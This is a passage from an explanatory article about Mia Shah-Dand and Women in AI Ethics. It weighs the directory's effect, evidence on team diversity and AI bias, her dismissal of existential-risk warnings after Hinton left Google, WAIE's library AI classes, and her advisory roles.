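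WAIE could learn more at little cost by asking the several hundred women it has listed whether anyone offered them a job or a speaking slot after finding them there. It could also compare the line-ups of a few large AI conferences before and after their organisers used the directory. Shah-Dand wrote in the report that "a list by itself" can't solve the industry's diversity problem.

The women on the list offer some evidence, mostly about recognition. Renée Sieber, a professor on the 2025 list, said in McGill University's *AI Ethics in the Spotlight* that it "opens me up to people who can be siloed in other fields". *Hildebrandt in the Hall of Fame*, an announcement by Mireille Hildebrandt's research project COHUBICOL, opens with the question "what's in a list" before saying that she felt honoured. Universities and at least one law firm have published news items about the list. But these women's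 employers have press offices, and a freelance researcher in Nairobi would have more to gain from the list while being less likely to appear in a news item about it.

Press coverage of Shah-Dand is not entirely independent either. According to DeepFest, Forbes, the BBC and Politico have featured her work. The Forbes coverage is probably *Mia Shah-Dand's Mission to Close the AI Gender Gap*, a profile by the technology reporter Hessie Jones. It presents Shah-Dand as "building a counter narrative" that gives women due credit. Jones is also WAIE's media adviser, a donor, a mentor from the 2020 pilot and a member of the committees for the 2024 and 2025 lists. The profile may be accurate, but it is a colleague's account and can't independently confirm WAIE's results.

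### Status in 2026

WAIE still had a working website in 2026 but had become much less active. In January 2026, the newest post on the Women in AI Ethics blog was from July 2024. The last event with a known date is the March 2025 book festival. The most recent dated statement that Social Good Fund sponsors WAIE is in the May 2024 report.

There is also no sign of a 2026 list. On the previous year's timetable it would have come out in January, but in April the menu of editions on the Women in AI Ethics site still ended at 2025. In May the site's home page still described the list as annual. WAIE may have published an edition elsewhere or be running late, but the menu includes all seven earlier editions.

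## Public views on AI, teaching and advisory roles

Women in AI Ethics aims to get women recognised as experts, but Shah-Dand thinks the technology industry defines AI expertise too narrowly. In her view, it trusts computer scientists and engineers and hardly anyone else, which keeps women out because men dominate both professions. More women work in the humanities and social sciences, which the industry considers "lesser", as she wrote in the five-year report of Women in AI Ethics.

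Shah-Dand's fullest argument that AI has never belonged to engineers alone appeared in July 2023, in Women in AI Ethics' *Here are 8 Responsible AI roles*. She argues that the field has drawn on psychology, philosophy and political science since the 1940s. She also finds it disingenuous that people who idolise college dropouts such as Steve Jobs and Sam Altman want to police everyone else's credentials. In her view, "technoelite gatekeeping" does practical harm because it excludes people who know things that engineers don't.

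The eight roles in the post were at employers including Microsoft, TikTok and Anthropic, and most were in policy, law, communications or risk. They show that companies pay for these skills, but they are weaker evidence about who shapes the technology, since a communications manager may only explain decisions that engineers have already made. At least one role was poorly suited to people without technical training, because American Express wanted expertise in econometric modelling.

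In DeepFest's 2025 interview *AI Ethics*, she extended the argument to people who use AI at work. She said nurses and teachers should help decide how hospitals and schools use it, instead of technologists with no experience of either. She also cited research by the historian Mar Hicks and others that pay falls in fields that women come to dominate. This is a problem for her own advice, because WAIE encourages women in law and human resources to move into AI through non-technical jobs, which could become the badly paid part of the industry if Hicks is right. Shah-Dand said the pay gap should be closed as well, but she didn't explain how.

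### Homogeneous teams and biased systems

In 2022 Shah-Dand told Nordic Engineers that "every AI/tech failure" comes from a lack of diversity in the teams that design and develop the technology. Her examples were flawed image recognition, biased hiring systems and racist predictive models. She argued that engineers from the same few universities and companies share the same blind spots, and that a more varied team would notice more.

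The word "every" is too strong. When a chatbot fails by inventing a reference, there is no obvious reason to blame the make-up of the team that built it. Even bias has several possible causes. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) lists eight, including training data, requirements, testing and developers' own assumptions.

Training data can cause bias by leaving some people out or by recording past discrimination. If the target is badly chosen, the system may accurately predict the wrong thing. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, 2021) gives the example of a healthcare algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to estimate how much care they needed. Black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them, and the algorithm underestimated their needs.

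Poor testing lets such faults through. A system with good average accuracy can still fail badly for one group, and nobody will know unless someone checks that group separately. Shah-Dand's best example is Joy Buolamwini's finding that commercial facial recognition was less accurate for dark-skinned women. Being a Black woman plausibly helped Buolamwini think of the test, but any team could have copied it once she had shown how to do it.

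The most direct experiment on the causes of bias goes against Shah-Dand's claim. In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had about 400 machine learning engineers write programs to predict people's mathematical ability from the details on a job application. They randomly gave some engineers training data from an unrepresentative sample and others data without this flaw, so both groups should have had a similar mix of engineers. The biased predictions came mostly from the unrepresentative data.

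Two more groups worked with the flawed data but also received help. A reminder that algorithms can be biased made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Adding a short paper on how to correct the data worked for engineers who understood it, but most didn't follow the advice.

Cowgill and colleagues also found no evidence that women or engineers from minorities wrote less biased programs. This result is less certain for Black and Latino engineers, who made up only about 5% of the engineers (around 20 people), than for women, who made up 29%.

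One result does support mixed teams. Two men's predictions tended to be wrong in similar ways, so averaging them kept many of the errors. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's cancelled some of the errors out. This made the predictions more accurate overall, although that isn't the same as removing bias against a particular group.

The experiment also had an important limitation. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga point out that the engineers worked alone, rather than in teams, on a task that the researchers had already defined. The researchers had chosen the target, the measure of success and the input variables, and had disguised the variables' names, so an engineer who might have objected to a suspicious variable had no chance to. But many real companies assign work in a similar way, and hiring a more diverse group of programmers there might change little unless they could also question the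 task.

In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026), Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues tested that earlier stage by asking 27 pairs of software engineering students to rank 24 proposed features for a fictional bank's lending system. Some features were fair, some unfair and some neutral. Thirteen pairs included at least one LGBTQIA+ student.

| Average per pair | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
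|---|---|---|
| Unfair features rejected | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fair features given top priority | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Both combined | 6.92 | 6.50 |

The diverse pairs were better at rejecting unfair features but worse at promoting fair ones, which left them ahead by less than half a feature. With so few pairs, the difference could easily be chance, and Magalhães and colleagues did not use statistical tests. They decided after the exercise to compare pairs by sexual orientation, because that gave them two groups of similar size. "Promotes" is a strong word for this result, and we can't tell from the study whether gender or race would make a difference.

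Interview evidence is more favourable. De Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed 25 professionals on four AI projects at a company in Brazil and Portugal. They said diversity helped their teams spot bias and think about users unlike themselves. But these are team members' opinions, and the study did not compare their products with those of less diverse teams.

Shah-Dand's claim is much more convincing as a claim about early decisions. A team has to choose the target, decide whether the data is good enough and think of groups to test, so its make-up could affect all the technical causes of bias. She said that diverse perspectives should be there "from the start" and not as an afterthought. But if every bad dataset counts as proof that the team was too uniform to notice the problem, no result could count against this version of the claim.

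The evidence supports treating a diverse team as one possible safeguard, along with better data and testing by group. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026), which draws on practitioners' accounts, takes roughly this view. It treats limited team diversity and developers' failure to consider diverse users as separate warning signs, a useful distinction because a team can have either problem without the other.

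According to Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, diversity is more likely to improve a group's work when power is fairly equal and leaders support people from marginalised groups. Without these conditions, hiring people from those groups and expecting better results may set them up to fail.

Shah-Dand had dropped the word "every" from this argument by 2025, when she told DeepFest that the underrepresentation of women and minorities "shows up as bias in AI models" and that including them is critical to preventing discrimination. She also said that investing in women would "spur innovation" and create economic opportunities. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga are wary of relying on this kind of argument, because people from excluded groups then have to justify their presence by improving performance. The case for giving women a fair chance at these jobs doesn't depend on whether they write less biased software.

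### AI hype and the Hinton post

Shah-Dand also told Nordic Engineers that technology companies and the researchers they fund "control the popular narratives" about AI. She connected this with AI hype, or exaggerated claims about what AI can do now or will do soon. She also counts frightening claims as hype, as became clear when Geoffrey Hinton left Google.

Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, announced his departure from Google in May 2023. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported that he said he wanted to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google" and added that Google had "acted very responsibly".

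Shah-Dand replied in a Women in AI Ethics blog post, *Changing the things we cannot accept*, which is hostile to Hinton and to warnings that AI could threaten humanity's survival. She wrote that technology billionaires' "manufactured angst over imagined existential risks of the future" was "an effective marketing ploy". She argued that fear sells AI as it sells guns, and that none of these men intended to stop investing. She also argued that words like "sentience" and "singularity" shift the blame from wealthy creators to their machines. She placed Hinton among the technology celebrities who "shill panic-as-a-business".

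Much of the post is about unequal treatment, and this part is more persuasive. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell lost their jobs at Google after pointing out the risks of large language models, while Hinton left on good terms and made headlines around the world. Shah-Dand quoted the scholar Safiya Noble, who said she knew people who had warned about Google without collecting $44 million along the way. As a remedy, Shah-Dand proposed hiring women and funding minority-led work on technology ethics.

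Her case against existential risk is weaker because it is almost entirely about motive, and a company can profit from a warning that is true. She called the risks "imagined" but didn't discuss the arguments about whether people could lose control of advanced AI. The marketing explanation also fits Hinton less well than it fits an executive, since he had just quit his job at an AI company. Shah-Dand would probably answer that fame is valuable too, as she accused the media of giving a platform to men who want to "stay rich and relevant".

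The post is a clear change in tone from 2018, when she introduced her first lists with warnings about "killer" robots and included a researcher from an AI safety group. She doesn't say in it, though, that AI is safe or that every future harm is imaginary. She doesn't seem to have softened since the post. In 2025 she recommended *The AI Con*, then a forthcoming book by the sociologist Alex Hanna, as a way "to demystify the hype around AI".

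Her suspicion of researchers who take technology companies' money raises an awkward question about WAIE, whose sponsors include Microsoft and two AI software companies. She has come closest to answering it in two blog posts. In the Hinton post, she said she had "mostly self-funded" WAIE "since 2018". The second post, Women in AI Ethics' *Fighting for OUR right to be heard* (2024), followed the March 2024 event with Congresswoman Yvette Clarke, where protesters prevented the planned discussion. In it, she called WAIE volunteer-run and "neither a tech billionaire's pet project nor a political lobby group".

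Neither post mentions the corporate sponsors. If she paid for most of WAIE herself, a sponsor would have had less power over it than an employer has over a researcher, so the comparison with company-funded research is not exact. But she did not explain why company money should compromise other people's work and not hers. Two months after the Clarke event, she was inviting companies to become partners. A published rule on what sponsors may influence would address this better than either post does.

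### AI classes in public libraries

WAIE responded to hype with free teaching. In the Women in AI Ethics post *‘AI for Communities’ is coming to a public library near you!*, Shah-Dand argues that false information spreads when "credible AI information sits behind paywalls and hype is free". This is only partly true. Newspapers and journals do charge, but a great deal of good material is free, including Elements of AI, an online course created by WAIE board member Teemu Roos. In another Women in AI Ethics post, she complained that most AI teaching is full of jargon, meant for children or too simplified to be useful. That may better explain why free material doesn't reach people.

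The classes began in summer 2023 under the name "AI for Communities". Brooklyn Public Library's *AI for Communities* (2023) advertised a one-hour online class on the evening of 27 July about generative AI, which produces text and images. The library followed it a week later with "Keeping Yourself Safe in the AI Age". The series for San Mateo County Libraries in California was also online and covered algorithms, generative AI and safety tools.

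WAIE designed the classes for people with different levels of knowledge, and particularly for "underserved communities". The classes covered some history of AI, the basics of regulation, and advice on privacy and dealing with AI at work, home and school. Online classes are easy to attend with a good internet connection, but they may miss some of the people WAIE most wanted to reach.

Shah-Dand objects to AI hype but has also offered public sessions on using AI. On 23 September 2023 she taught "Can Machines Think?", which Brooklyn Public Library's *University Open Air* programme described as an introduction to AI's history and the people behind it, with spoken exercises. A hackathon announced for 21 October was open to all ages and required no technical skills. Participants would learn to use generative AI and then look for its hidden biases and mistakes. The library said another University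 Open Air class, "AI for Everyone", would teach people "how to use AI successfully" and safely.

The published feedback is positive. One participant, who had been "pretty fuzzy about the whole topic", praised the presenter for breaking the ideas down. Another planned to use the class to make decisions about privacy and to help people confused by "panic news". But Women in AI Ethics chose these comments for its own report and did not say how many people attended. The report's list of what participants learned mostly repeats what the classes covered. The comments are good evidence that some people found the classes clear and useful, but not of how much a typical participant learned or remembered.

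### Committees and recent work

Shah-Dand has held three advisory or committee roles connected with this work:

| Role | Dates | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Board of advisors, Carnegie Council's Artificial Intelligence & Equality Initiative | Not published | Former member |
| Program committee, AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) conference | 2024 | Finished |
| Selection committee, Anita Borg Social Impact Abie Award | Not published | Apparently finished by 2025 |

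Carnegie Council lists her as a former board member, which independently confirms that role. The evidence for her roles on the award committee and the AIES program committee comes from her conference biographies. An older DeepFest biography describes her as a current member of the Carnegie board and the award committee, while the 2025 version says she "served on" all three bodies. A program committee normally reviews papers that other people submit, so the AIES role suggests that the organisers trusted her judgement, but it isn't evidence that she published research there.

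Her most recent conference appearance with a known year is DeepFest 2025, where she was listed for "The Big Debate: Ethics and Regulation". A DeepFest session description covers removing bias from algorithms and deciding who is accountable when AI makes a decision. The 2025 biography, the latest source for her teaching, describes her as a current faculty member of University Open Air.

According to the same biography, she is researching how socio-economic factors affect women's representation in AI and technology jobs. This would usefully add to her earlier arguments, which are much more about gender and race than about money. The biography doesn't name a paper, a research partner or a method, so it is unclear how far the project has got.

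There is very little information about her work in 2026. Carnegie Council's page describes her as chief executive of Lighthouse3 and founder of WAIE, but it is undated and its text may be several years old. Her biographies and WAIE's blog don't mention a talk, class or research paper from 2026. She may have been advising clients, which would leave little public trace.
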